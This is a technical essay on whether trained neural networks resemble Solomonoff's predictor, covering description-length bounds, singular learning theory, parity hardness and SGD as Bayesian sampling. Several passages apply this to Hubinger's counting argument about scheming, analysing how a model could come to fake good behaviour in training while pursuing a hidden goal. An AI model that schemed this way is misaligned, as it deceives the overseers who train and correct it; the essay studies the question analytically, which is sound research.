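Suppose the true rule is too slow to fit within the limits, but a 2,000-bit program that does fit approximates it and loses 0.01 bits more per label. Over a million labels, the learner loses at most 10,000 + 2,000 = 12,000 bits more than the true rule. Putnam's construction doesn't contradict this bound, because the bound compares the learner only with programs that fit within the limits.

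Changing the universal machine adds a fixed number of bits, as expected from the invariance theorem. The new machine also needs more time and memory to run the same programs, so a predictor that barely fits within the limits on one machine may exceed them on another.

### From programs to weights

For networks, Bushnaq replaces the list of programs with a bounded region of weight space and gives every point in it the same prior density. Take any weight setting w, and call another setting a near match if, on every possible input, the log-probabilities it gives to the labels differ from those of w by at most ε bits. The description length of w is then

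C(w, ε) = log2 (volume of the whole region / volume of the near matches)

If the near matches fill a share of 2^-300 of the region, C is 300 bits. For n labels, the bound is

learner's expected loss ≤ expected loss of w + n·ε + C(w, ε)

The proof is the same as for programs, with an integral in place of the sum. The probability the learner gives to all n labels is an average over the region, and leaving out everything except the near matches can only lower it. Each near match gives each label at least 2^-ε times the probability that w does, so the average is at least 2^-C · 2^-nε times the probability under w. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

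The tolerance ε can be chosen freely, and the best choice depends on the amount of data. Suppose C is 300 bits at ε = 0.001 and 466 bits at ε = 0.0001. With 100,000 labels, the extra terms add up to 400 bits at the looser tolerance and 476 at the tighter one. With 10 million labels, they add up to 10,300 and 1,466 bits respectively, so specifying the weights more precisely gives a smaller total.

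Singular learning theory studies how fast C grows as the tolerance tightens. It describes Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings compute the same function. Its main quantity is the learning coefficient λ. The volume of weight settings with error below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. For example, suppose the error near the best value of a single weight is the square of the distance from that value. To keep the error at or below 0.0001, the weight must stay within 0.01 of its best value, and λ is 1/2. If the error is instead the fourth power of the distance, the weight can be up to 0.1 away, and λ is 1/4.

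The standard theory measures average error over the distribution that supplied the training data, and assumes that later data come from the same distribution. This is a serious limitation for learned goals, because a robot that follows the green light and one that goes north behave identically in every training building and so count as equally good solutions. Bushnaq instead requires near matches to agree on all possible inputs, so the two goals have separate volumes. If training were Bayesian, the odds between them after training would be about 2 to the power of the difference in C.

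The argument about learned goals therefore depends on C, but the bound alone doesn't connect C to programs, since any prior can be rewritten as a description length. Bushnaq points out that a family of polynomials would satisfy his definition of a neural network, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials resembles one over programs.

### Two conjectures about translation

Bushnaq offers two conjectures connecting networks and programs. The first is that a learner that averages over bounded programs predicts as well as any weight setting w, apart from C(w, ε), the tolerance, and the bits needed to describe the architecture to the machine. The second is that a learner that averages over weights predicts as well as any bounded program, apart from the program's length, the tolerance, and the bits needed to set up the universal machine inside the network. If both were true, replacing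 programs with a network would be little more than a change of programming language.

Bushnaq guesses that something like the conjecture about programs standing in for networks is true, because a machine with enough time and memory can simulate any architecture to any chosen precision. He thinks the converse is false for networks in general, since many can't simulate a universal machine. Transformers that generate intermediate tokens can simulate one within bounded time and memory. He originally expected this to be enough for the converse to hold for them, but he could not complete the proof.

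The obstacle is that spare weights have less freedom than spare bits in a program. Suppose the network stores a program with one ReLU neuron for each bit, and its other weights simulate the machine that looks these bits up. If it has room for 10,000 bits and the program has 500, there are 9,500 spare neurons. In the program prior, spare bits can take any values, but a spare neuron might fire and disturb the computation. A very negative bias, the constant term in the neuron's sum, keeps it from firing. Its other weights can then vary a good deal without any effect, as long as the bias stays very negative and the incoming weights stay too small to overcome it.

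Bushnaq's attempts therefore kept producing a bound that multiplies the program's length by a factor greater than 1. He gives no value for this factor. If it were 1.5, a 500-bit program would allow an excess loss of 750 bits. The effect on prediction would be modest because this limit doesn't grow with the amount of data.

The factor matters much more for ranking goals. If it applied exactly, a 20-bit advantage would become a 30-bit one, raising the odds from about a million to one to about a billion to one. In Hubinger's formal argument, the number of 30-bit scheming objectives needed to outweigh a single 20-bit aligned one would rise from 1,024 to 32,768 (2^15).

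Proving the conjecture with this factor would establish even less, because it would give only a function's minimum share. The coding argument from the random-network experiments gives a maximum of about 2^-K. If following the green light takes 1,000 bits and going north takes 1,020, then, ignoring fixed costs, the green-light function's share would be between 2^-1,500 and 2^-1,000, and the northward function's share between 2^-1,530 and 2^-1,020. The green-light function's share could be up to 2^530 times larger than the northward function's, or up to 2^480 times smaller. Unlike the constant in the invariance theorem, this uncertainty grows with the length of the programs.

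A commenter suggested trying recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size internal state from one step to the next, like a work tape. Bushnaq had not tried them, but expected that it would be just as difficult to store a program in them without wasting degrees of freedom in the weights. He said a storage scheme would work if every bit of every weight outside the simulated machine stored a bit of the program. A less efficient scheme would also work if the leftover bits were free to vary.

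### Large volume without a short program

The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse doubts that volume in weight space can explain simplicity without further assumptions. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse argues that what a Bayesian learner favours depends on its prior over weights and its parameter-function map, and that singular learning theory abstracts away from both. A region of weight space can have a low learning coefficient even when its weights compute a complex function.

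One example is a learner with a single weight w that computes (1 + w³)·x² for inputs x between −1 and 1. At w = 0 it computes x², and at w = −1 it always returns 0, which takes a shorter program in most languages. Its output stays within 0.001 of x² for any w between −0.1 and 0.1, but stays within 0.001 of zero only when w is in an interval about 0.00067 wide around −1. The function x² therefore takes up about 300 times as much of the weight space as the simpler zero function.

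Daniel Murfet, one of the main developers of the theory's applications to deep learning, accepted the general point. He replied that K measures how much information it takes to specify a machine from scratch, whereas the learning coefficient measures how much it takes to refine weights that are already almost right. In his view, the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalize at all, but it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data.

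Skalse does believe that volume and simplicity go together in real networks, because of the bias that experiments with random weights found in the parameter-function map. Once that bias is assumed, he sees no need for the rest of the theory. Dmitry Vaintrob, another participant, defended the learning coefficient as closer to what happens in training, because it describes the surface on which training moves. This is a reasonable argument that the coefficient is useful, but it doesn't show that the coefficient is a program length.

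One way to bring the two closer is to study a learner whose weights are program code. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) builds one from a universal Turing machine with three tapes, which hold the code of the machine to simulate, its working memory and its current state. Each position in the code holds a probability distribution over symbols instead of a single symbol, so one program can change smoothly into another, and ordinary programs are special points in a continuous space. The learner must find code that maps given inputs to the right final states. If the simulated machine never uses some instruction for these inputs, that instruction can take any value without changing the result, as a spare bit can.

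Murfet and William Troiani continue this line of work in *Programs as Singularities* (2025), where the singularities are points at which the set of equally good parameters has an irregular shape. The setting can be used to study how a program's internal structure affects the geometry around it. But the code space of a smoothed Turing machine differs from the weight space of a transformer, so any result about it would need something like Bushnaq's unproved translation to apply to transformers.

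### Small weights and short programs

Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so favours networks with small weights. Musat proves that, for one class of networks, the smallest weights that compute a function correspond closely to its shortest program.

The networks are transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly to a growing memory. Every weight is a multiple of some fixed step δ, up to a maximum size. To measure the total weight, Musat raises the absolute value of each weight to a power p of at least 1 and adds up the results. Dividing by δ^p gives a number N. If every weight is either 0 or δ, N is simply the number of non-zero weights. The theorem is that the smallest possible N for a function f satisfies

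N ≈ K(f) / log2 K(f)

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) goes to infinity. The proof translates in both directions.

To turn a network into a program, Musat first removes every neuron whose incoming weights are all zero, which leaves at most about N neurons. A program can then list the non-zero weights, with about log2 N bits for each position and a number of bits proportional to N for everything else. Adding a fixed simulator gives a program of about N·log2 N bits, so K can't be much larger than that. Therefore, N is at least about K / log2 K.

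Musat turns a program of K bits into a network by storing it in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a large square matrix. The positions of the non-zero entries carry far more information than their values, since each entry could have been in many places. For long programs, a matrix with about K / log2 K non-zero entries has at least 2^K possible patterns, enough to give each K-bit program its own. Two counters step through the rows and columns to read the pattern, and a fixed group of weights then runs the program. The counters need relatively few weights, so the network's total weight is close to the minimum.

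The theorem holds only in the limit as K goes to infinity. With Musat's matrix size, a program of a million bits needs about 375,000 non-zero entries, whereas K / log2 K is only about 50,000. Below 65,536 bits, the formula for the number of entries gives no usable answer. Near a million bits, 20 additional bits of program correspond to about one additional non-zero weight. The terms that the theorem ignores are tens of thousands of times larger than that, so the theorem can't be used to determine which of two capable models is simpler if their goals differ by 20 bits.

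Musat also relates the theorem to training. Suppose training minimizes the number of bits needed to correct the model's errors plus λ times the total weight, where λ is now the strength of weight decay. If λ·δ^p is close to the logarithm of the length of the best possible description of the data, the penalty is close to K. The network that minimizes the sum then compresses the data almost as well as the best program under the universal prior. λ therefore has to increase as tasks get more complex, but only logarithmically.

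The result concerns the global optimum, the best of all possible weight settings. Musat doesn't analyse whether training reaches it, and calls this an important limitation. The comparison is also only with the single most probable program. Musat doubts that the whole posterior under common weight priors, such as a bell curve, resembles Solomonoff's, partly because of the earlier negative result about weights drawn independently from the same distribution.

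The logarithm causes another difficulty. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so there are about N^N functions whose smallest network has total weight N. If each had a prior probability proportional to β^-N for some fixed β, their combined probability would be proportional to (N/β)^N. However large β is, this grows without limit once N exceeds it, so the probabilities can't add up to 1. A network can therefore have the minimum weight for its function even though there is no natural prior in which low weight plays the role that short length plays for programs.

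Musat also derives a guarantee for new data. For networks that fit n random training examples perfectly, the error rate on further examples from the same source is, with high probability, at most about N·log2 N / n, plus smaller terms. With N = 1,000 and a million examples, the main term is about 1%, however large the network is. But a building where the green door faces south doesn't come from the same source as the training buildings, so this guarantee, unlike Bushnaq's bound, doesn't cover the cases that separate the robot's goals.

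### Small circuits and narrow networks

Musat's theorem applies only to looped networks. For ordinary networks, which have a fixed number of layers, the natural measure of simplicity is circuit size. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies ResNets, networks in which each layer adds its output to its input. He measures their complexity by a weighted sum of the absolute values of their parameters, and proves upper and lower bounds relating this sum to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function.

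Jacot's theory covers real-valued functions that circuits can only approximate. The number of gates may grow as ε^-γ as the permitted error ε shrinks, where γ must be greater than 2, so halving the error may take more than four times as many gates. Jacot calls this regime "Harder than Monte Carlo", after the method of estimating an average from random samples, which needs four times as many samples to halve the error. In this regime, the set of functions that circuits can approximate is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set.

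Jacot concludes that minimizing the norm finds a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. This guarantee is loose, since it could permit a circuit with about a million nodes when the smallest has 1,000. Ebtekar and colleagues add that it is not yet clear whether practical training methods minimize this norm. Ranking functions by the norm also differs from ranking them by program length, because the 300-bit scrambling program may need an enormous circuit. If training minimized Jacot's norm, it would avoid goals that take a lot of computation to apply, even if people can state them briefly.

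Both theorems are about the best network for a function. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) instead study how much of the weight space different functions occupy, which we need to know to describe the prior. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, Buzaglo and colleagues prove that in wide feedforward networks, functions that a much narrower network could also compute occupy a disproportionately large part of the space. So if someone drew random weights until a network fitted the training data, that network would tend to behave like a narrow one, as long as some narrow network fits the data.

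Of these results, this one comes closest to the lower bound that the argument about learned goals requires, and it doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Narrow networks are related to short programs, since small networks can encode small circuits, but the two aren't quite the same. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs. The result also assumes that weights are chosen at random from those that fit the data, which ordinary training does only approximately, if at all.

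Shaw and colleagues (2026) instead design the prior themselves. According to Musat, they use the universality of transformers to assign probabilities to sets of weights according to the algorithmic complexity of the function those weights compute. They also propose an objective that developers could minimize to find transformers of low complexity. The comparison with Solomonoff's predictor might hold for a network trained this way, but that would not show that it holds for networks trained in the usual way.

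### The program-synthesis hypothesis

Some researchers think the evidence from trained networks already supports the comparison, even without a proof. Zach Furman sets out their case in *Deep learning as program synthesis*. He hypothesizes that deep learning works because it performs a tractable search for simple algorithms that explain the data. By an algorithm he means a solution built from small pieces that each use only a few inputs, as a circuit is built from gates. He says that many researchers at leading AI companies already hold this hypothesis, and that it still needs a formal statement.

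His main examples include the network that learned to add with angles and InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues examined in 2020. They found a neuron that responds to dog heads and traced its strongest inputs to neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Neurons for car bodies, wheels and windows feed into one for cars. The network also uses the same edge detectors for many kinds of object, much as a programmer reuses a subroutine.

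Furman also cites a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained the same image classifier once on correct labels and once on random ones. It fitted both sets almost perfectly but generalized only from the correct labels. Furman's explanation is that a short program exists for the correct labels, while random labels require a long table. The result fits the hypothesis well, but it would also fit many other kinds of simplicity bias. For example, the bias toward repetitive output tables in the seven-bit experiments also separates structured labels from random ones, without reference to a universal machine.

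Furman concedes that researchers have fully decoded very few networks, so the clean examples might be exceptions. But he argues that researchers may fail to find programs because their tools are poor. Someone who measured the voltages of individual transistors in a games console would probably not work out the game's code, even though the console is running it. This is a fair reason not to count messy networks as evidence against the hypothesis, but it doesn't make them evidence for it.

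Furman also acknowledges a conceptual gap between programs, which are discrete, and weights, which are continuous. If one weight setting implements program A and another implements program B, moving gradually from one to the other changes the network's behaviour smoothly, so there is no obvious point at which A becomes B. Furman suggests that degenerate weight settings, such as those with neurons that never fire, may supply the missing structure, because a network with such neurons is effectively a smaller network. The same spare neurons cause trouble in Bushnaq's proof.

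In the comments, Artemy Kolchinsky objected that a network is already a program in the sense of Solomonoff's theory, and that all networks with the same architecture and precision have the same length. He argued that the claim should therefore be that training finds simple functions, since two programs that compute the same function generalize identically. Furman answered that gradient descent depends directly only on the current weights and their surroundings, not on the function, and that two settings of the weights that compute the same function can develop differently under further training. He therefore places an "effective program", which still lacks a definition, between the weights and the function. This is close to what Belrose suspected Hubinger of believing.

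Kolchinsky's other objection is harder to answer. The choice of architecture affects how well networks generalize, and so does data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training examples. Neither should matter much if ordinary architectures supplied a universal simplicity prior on their own. He suggested that the additive constant in K may matter more when data are scarce. That would be consistent with a universal prior, but the architecture's particular biases would then decide the outcome wherever the data don't determine the answer, as with the robot's two goals.

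Another commenter, who had done a doctorate in a program synthesis lab, at first saw little in the essay beyond the familiar idea that learning programs is a general form of curve fitting. Furman replied that fitting a polynomial is not a search over programs in any interesting sense. The question for him is why networks behave as if they preferred simple programs when nobody put that preference into the training objective.

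Kolchinsky also asked whether the hypothesis means that a function's weight in the prior is the probability that a network with random weights computes it. Furman thought there was a good chance that this was "like 80% of the story". He said the rest depends on how gradient descent moves through weight space, because some functions have non-negligible weight in the prior but training will almost never reach them.

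## Simple functions that gradient descent cannot find

Even when a function has a short program and fits easily into a small network, gradient descent may be unable in practice to find the weights. The standard example is parity, the XOR of a group of bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

### A parity hidden among 100 bits

Suppose each input consists of 100 random bits and the label is the parity of some of them, but the learner isn't told which ones. A 100-bit string can specify the subset, with a 1 for each included position. With a routine for computing parity, the whole program might take 200 bits. The universal predictor's total log loss would be at most about 200 bits higher than that of someone who knew the subset, however many labels it had to predict.

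An ordinary computer can find the subset too, using Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations. With three input bits, for example, the unknowns are s1, s2 and s3, each 1 if its position counts and 0 if not. If the input 110 has label 1, then s1 + s2 is odd. If 011 has label 1, then s2 + s3 is odd. If 010 has label 0, then s2 is 0, so s1 and s3 must both be 1. For 100 unknowns, the method takes about a million simple steps. With 110 random examples, the chance that more than one subset fits is below one in a thousand.

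A small network can also represent the function. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, construct one that computes the parity of k relevant bits with a single hidden layer of k + 1 ReLU neurons. This works because parity depends only on how many relevant bits are 1, and ReLU neurons can combine to form a zigzag function of that number.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, generated images of 169 squares, each black with probability one half, and labelled them by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons on 1,000 images, far more than Gaussian elimination would need. The network learned the training labels but still did no better than guessing on new images.

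Random networks rarely compute parities. In the experiments with five input bits, the function that checks whether two bits are equal, an inverted two-bit parity, never appeared in 100 million draws. But a low prior can't account for gradient descent's whole failure to learn parities. A network with 101 hidden neurons and 100 inputs has about 10,300 weights. If each has 16 bits and all settings are equally likely, the right setting has a prior probability of at least 2^-165,000. By the same inequality that gives Solomonoff's guarantee, a Bayesian learner with this prior would have a total log loss of at most 165,000 bits before it had learned the parity. That is a lot of data, but far less than gradient descent appears to need.

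### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. A learner that has identified 49 of the 50 relevant bits therefore scores 50%, the same as one that has identified none, so accuracy does not reflect its progress.

Michael Kearns proved this in 1998 for a model of learning called statistical queries. The learner chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all examples, to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent on large batches fits this model well, because each entry of the gradient is an average over examples.

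For a hidden subset S, the average splits into two parts:

answer = a part that is the same for every S + c_S

The learner can get information about the subset only from c_S. Because the parities are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of c_S over all subsets add up to at most 1. There are 2^100 subsets, so the typical size of c_S is at most 2^-50, or about 10^-15.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.001. At most a million subsets can have a c_S larger than that, since a million squares of 0.001 already add up to 1. For all other subsets, the reply can be the part that doesn't depend on S, so one query rules out at most a million of about 10^30 possibilities. Ruling out half of them takes more than 10^23 queries. Larger batches don't solve this, because the average of N random examples is off by about 1/√N, so detecting a signal of 2^-50 takes about 2^100 examples.

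Abbe and Sandon prove that full gradient descent with a tiny amount of random noise needs at least 2^(n/10) steps to learn a random parity on n input bits, if n is large enough. The result holds for networks of moderate size with any starting weights. Gaussian elimination would still work with noise that small on the labels, so gradient descent fails because it averages over examples.

Shoshani and Shamir set out to fill two gaps in Kearns's theorem. The theorem lets an adversary choose the errors in the answers, and it shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, whereas in practice networks fail even on the parity of all the bits. No theorem can show that every algorithm fails on a single known function like this one, because an algorithm could simply output it. Shoshani and Shamir therefore study networks with one hidden ReLU layer, trained from ordinary random starting weights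 by gradient descent with random noise. They prove that the number of steps needed for any real progress grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits, whichever bits those are. Some weight settings have a large gradient, for example equal weights on all the relevant bits, but random weights are almost never close to them. The constants are loose, and for training runs of ordinary length their theorem applies only to parities of at least several hundred bits.

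### Sparse parities and hidden progress

Parity is much easier to learn when it depends on only a few bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network, including small transformers, on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits among n = 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every case within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, which is close to the statistical-query limit of about n^k. There are only 27,405 ways to choose four bits from 30, compared with about 10^29 ways to choose 50 from 100.

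During training, accuracy stayed at chance for a long stretch before the error suddenly dropped, as it might in a blind search. But a blind search would sometimes succeed early, and Barak and colleagues never saw this in a million runs. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples came up.

The gradient of a single neuron shows how training can find the k relevant bits of a parity among n inputs. Suppose the neuron has equal weights on all inputs and fires when most of the bits are 1. For a relevant input, the gradient measures how well this majority vote correlates with the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits. For an irrelevant input, it measures the correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits, which is weaker. The relevant weights therefore get slightly larger updates, long before the error changes. The difference shrinks roughly as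 n^(-(k-1)/2). Ignoring constants, finding three bits among 100 this way takes about 10,000 examples, while finding nine takes about 10^16. In the experiments, the scaling also got worse at larger n.

Gradient descent's difficulty with longer parities need not come from getting trapped in a local minimum, a setting that every small change makes worse. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for tree tensor networks, simplified models in which each node multiplies together the results from its branches. These models can compute any parity, and gradient descent has the same trouble learning parities with them. Yet for every target that such a model can represent exactly, any local minimum that also has the smallest possible weights is a global minimum.

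The failure comes from saddle points, where the slope is zero but the error still decreases in some direction. Near a half-learned parity of n bits, moving a small distance r lowers the error by at most about r^(n/2). For 100 bits and r = 0.1, that is around 10^-50, ignoring constants, so the error surface is flat for practical purposes. Ordinary networks can also have bad local minima, so the theorem shows only that this kind of failure doesn't require them.

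Networks learn many other things, so practical tasks must differ from parity in some way that matters. Abbe and Sandon suggest that for images, the difference may be that what the network has to learn correlates with individual pixels. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network probably computes something slightly correlated with that pixel, and training can start from that correlation.

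### Functions that hide their keys

Gaussian elimination can rescue a learner from parity, but for some functions with short programs no efficient method is likely to exist at all.

A pseudorandom function is a fast routine that takes a secret key and an input. If the key is chosen at random, no efficient test can distinguish the routine, without the key, from a function that assigns a random output to every input. Cryptographers believe that good ciphers behave this way. If the routine can be written in 10,000 bits and the key is 128 bits long, K is at most about 10,128 bits, plus a constant for the reference machine. The universal predictor would lose at most that much in total, or about 0.01 bits per label over a million labels.

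Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, cite Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant (1994) for the result that no efficient learner can match this in general. In its simplest form, the argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose an efficient learner could see random inputs with one-bit labels from the cipher and then predict new labels with 60% accuracy, whatever the key.
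2. Someone hands us a sealed box that contains either the cipher with a random key or a truly random function.
3. We feed the box random 128-bit inputs, give the learner the results as training data, and test its predictions on 1,000 fresh inputs.
4. If the box holds a random function, the fresh labels are new coin flips, so the learner gets about 500 right.
5. If it holds the cipher, the learner gets about 600 right. We guess "cipher" if the score is above 550, and we are wrong less than once in a thousand times.
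6. The learner has given us an efficient test that tells the cipher from a random function. By assumption no such test exists, so neither does the learner.

The assumption is unproved but mild. It holds if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without them, most of modern cryptography would be insecure.

This limits what even a complete proof of Bushnaq's conjectures would imply. A large enough network can encode both the cipher and its key, so a Bayesian learner that averaged over all weight settings would eventually predict the labels well. Under the same assumption, training could not reach that accuracy in a feasible time. Two learners with the same architecture and prior can therefore perform very differently on a function with a short program.

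### Three gaps between the predictor and the network

The cases so far separate Solomonoff's predictor from an ordinary training run at three points.

| Gap | Function that shows it | What can learn it | What cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable and computable | Putnam's sequence, built against a given predictor | Solomonoff's predictor | The computable predictor it was built against |
| Computable and efficient | A pseudorandom function with an unknown key | A search through all keys | Any efficient learner, if the cipher is secure |
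| Efficient and gradient descent | A parity of 50 unknown bits among 100 | Gaussian elimination | Ordinary gradient descent, as far as anyone knows |

Bushnaq's bounded learner is computable because it is compared only with programs that halt within a time limit, but it still has to run an astronomical number of them. Even for the cipher alone, trying all 2^128 keys at 10^18 per second would take about ten trillion years.

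The gap between efficient learners and gradient descent depends much more on the details of the network, and the right starting weights can eliminate it.

### Networks built to run other learners

Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD on a specially designed network can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, with almost the same accuracy. The starting weights don't depend on the function to be learned, so for parity they contain no information about which subset of the input bits determines the output.

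The construction uses the weights as memory. At each step, control neurons select a few weights, and the gradient changes those weights to record the current example. Another part of the network is a circuit whose activation function is flat at the values its neurons take, so its gradients are zero and training doesn't change it. While the network is storing examples, its output stays near one half, which matches neither of the two labels, so every example produces an error and changes the weights. After the last example, the circuit reads the memory, runs an algorithm such as Gaussian elimination and outputs the answer, so SGD's only role is to store the examples.

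The original construction uses one example per step because averaging would erase the individual examples. Larger batches need more precise gradients, since changing one example in a batch of b moves the average gradient by only about 1/b, and coarser rounding can hide that change. Abbe and colleagues prove that SGD can imitate any learner that works from examples if the gradient rounding step, ρ, is smaller than 1/(8b). For a batch of 1,000, this takes about 13 bits. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², where n is the number of inputs, SGD can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm. With 8-bit gradients and 100 inputs, this applies to batches well above 300,000.

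Ordinary training often has enough precision for small batches, so rounding can't be the main reason it fails on parity. It lacks the elimination circuit, which random weights will practically never contain by chance. Abbe and Sandon say that their own choices are "in many ways unreasonable", including a learning rate so high that training keeps overshooting. They also say that running the algorithm directly would be far more efficient. They conjecture that SGD from random weights fails on functions like parity even without added noise.

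Vaintrob's essay *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* states that parity is not learnable in polynomial time. It counts a problem as learnable if a network of moderate size can learn it by SGD with some choice of batch size and initialization. Taken literally, the claim conflicts with Abbe and Sandon's theorem, so it needs a limit on precision or a restriction to ordinary starting weights.

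### Chains of partial solutions

In the discussion by Lucius and colleagues, Vaintrob generalizes from parity to argue that training picks the most efficient solution among small modifications of what the network already computes, rather than the most efficient solution overall. Anything the network learns must therefore have a "learning story" that connects it to a generic starting point. He concludes that the solution favoured by the true Bayesian prior is not learnable in any interesting real-world setting.

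A chain of intermediate results can make parity much easier to find. Suppose 50 of the 100 bits count, and the training data also give the parity of the first two relevant bits, the first three, and so on. If each stage can use the previous result as an input, the learner has to find one pair among 4,950 and then one more bit at a time. There are fewer than 10,000 candidates in all, instead of 10^29, even though the final function and the length of its shortest program are unchanged.

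Vaintrob also points to networks that learn group operations, such as addition modulo 113. He says their solutions tend to be more modular than the most efficient solutions. Kaarel describes a possible explanation in which training adds up many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance. Such circuits would make good intermediate steps because each helps a little on its own.

But a partial solution need not visibly reduce the error. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, the weights moved steadily toward the right bits while the error stayed at chance. They also trained a deep network to near-perfect accuracy on a parity that layer-by-layer training could not learn at all. Training seems to require a gradient signal that stands out from the noise at each stage, which is a weaker condition than requiring each stage to predict better than the last. Vaintrob is unsure how far the parity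 proof extends. In the comments on *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, he says that it relies on parities being uncorrelated, although he thinks there is plenty of evidence for training stories in both toy models and language models.

Bushnaq agrees that it matters which solutions training can find, but he doesn't accept that this limits a trained system to what local search can reach. Through local updates, a system might learn rules for deciding what to think about next, eventually ones as sophisticated as formal logic, and these could lead it to ideas far from where it started. Vaintrob similarly allows that a network that already had suitable concepts of language and logic could solve parity in polynomial time, though by a less direct route than the shortest program. For example, a language model that can write and run code could solve the 100-bit problem by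 elimination, without any change to its weights.

Kaarel isn't convinced that Bayesian learning on networks generalizes as well as ordinary training does. His rough calculations suggest that for very wide networks, Bayesian learning is more like fitting a curve than choosing a small circuit, though he warns that they may be wrong. If he is right, gradient descent sometimes improves on the prior.

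### Goals that training cannot reach

The argument about learned goals ranks candidates by description length and assumes that training could find any of them. Suppose the front of the building has 100 windows, and the delivery robot's developers want it to use the left-hand door whenever an odd number of a particular 50 are lit. One sentence and a list of 100 bits specify this goal. But a robot that watched 49 of the right windows would earn no more reward than one that ignored them all. If the windows light up at random, training would almost certainly never produce the robot the developers wanted, even with a perfect reward signal.

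The original two goals, following the green light and going north, are different because each depends on one simple feature of the door, and even a slight tendency toward either one earns a little more reward. Training can reach both, so we can't use reachability to predict which one it will produce, although one may be quicker to learn than the other.

Gradient descent might have trouble finding a schemer. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond training, some understanding that it is in training, and a plan to behave well for the sake of that goal. If these affect the model's behaviour only in combination, a model with one or two of them performs no better than a model with none, and there is little gradient signal to develop the rest. However, the parts may be useful separately. Long-range planning helps with long tasks, and knowing how developers train models helps to predict text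 about AI. A model might acquire both for these reasons and then be only a small change away from scheming. We can't tell from the theorems about parity which description fits a real model.

The intended goal could be just as hard for training to reach. "Do what the developers would want if they understood the situation" is a short instruction, but it may earn no more reward than a cruder rule until the model understands the developers' judgment well. "Do what gets a high rating" can start to increase reward much earlier, so training might settle on it even if the two rules are almost the same length.

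In Hubinger's formal argument, 30-bit scheming objectives outweigh a single 20-bit aligned one if there are more than 1,024 of them. A million would outweigh it by a factor of about 1,000. If training can reach only one in 2,000 of that million, about 500 remain, and the aligned objective outweighs them. But if training can't reach the aligned objective, a single reachable scheming objective is enough to outweigh it. No one has measured what fraction of either kind of objective training can reach in any real system, and the mathematics of parity gives no reason to expect harmful goals to be harder to reach than benign ones.

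A capable model might later come to pursue an objective that gradient descent could not have reached directly from random weights. If Bushnaq is right that local training can produce a system that reasons its way to distant ideas, that system might also reason its way to an objective like this.

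## Training that stops before it converges

The argument about learned goals depends on gradient descent selecting candidates roughly in proportion to their prior weight, even where it can find all of them. A trained network would then be like a random draw from the posterior, the distribution over functions that Bayesian learning produces by combining the prior with the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to make an assumption like this in 2018, and two of them later helped to test it.

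### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S:

P_SGD(f|S) = probability that training from random initial weights ends at f

P_B(f|S) = probability that a network with random weights computes f, given that it fits S

In the main experiment, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones by training on 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, so they could distinguish up to 2^100 functions, or about 10^30.

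To estimate P_SGD, they trained a million networks and counted how often each function came up. They stopped each run after the first full pass through the data at which the network made no training errors. Random weights fit all 10,000 images too rarely to estimate P_B by sampling them directly, so they drew a million functions from a neural network Gaussian process, which describes very wide networks. Belrose had suggested this process to Hubinger as a realistic prior.

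The two sets of results agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both, and each function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions found in both samples covered 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian draws. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for image networks trained on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network trained on film reviews, and several variants of SGD.

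They concluded that the bias towards functions that generalize comes mainly from the parameter-function map, with the optimizer adding smaller effects. For example, with the Adam optimizer, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on batch size.

Training and Bayesian sampling no longer agreed when 20% of the training labels were replaced with random ones. The functions that appeared in both samples still accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the training runs ended at one of them. Test error was 13.4% after training and 5.8% for the Bayesian draws.

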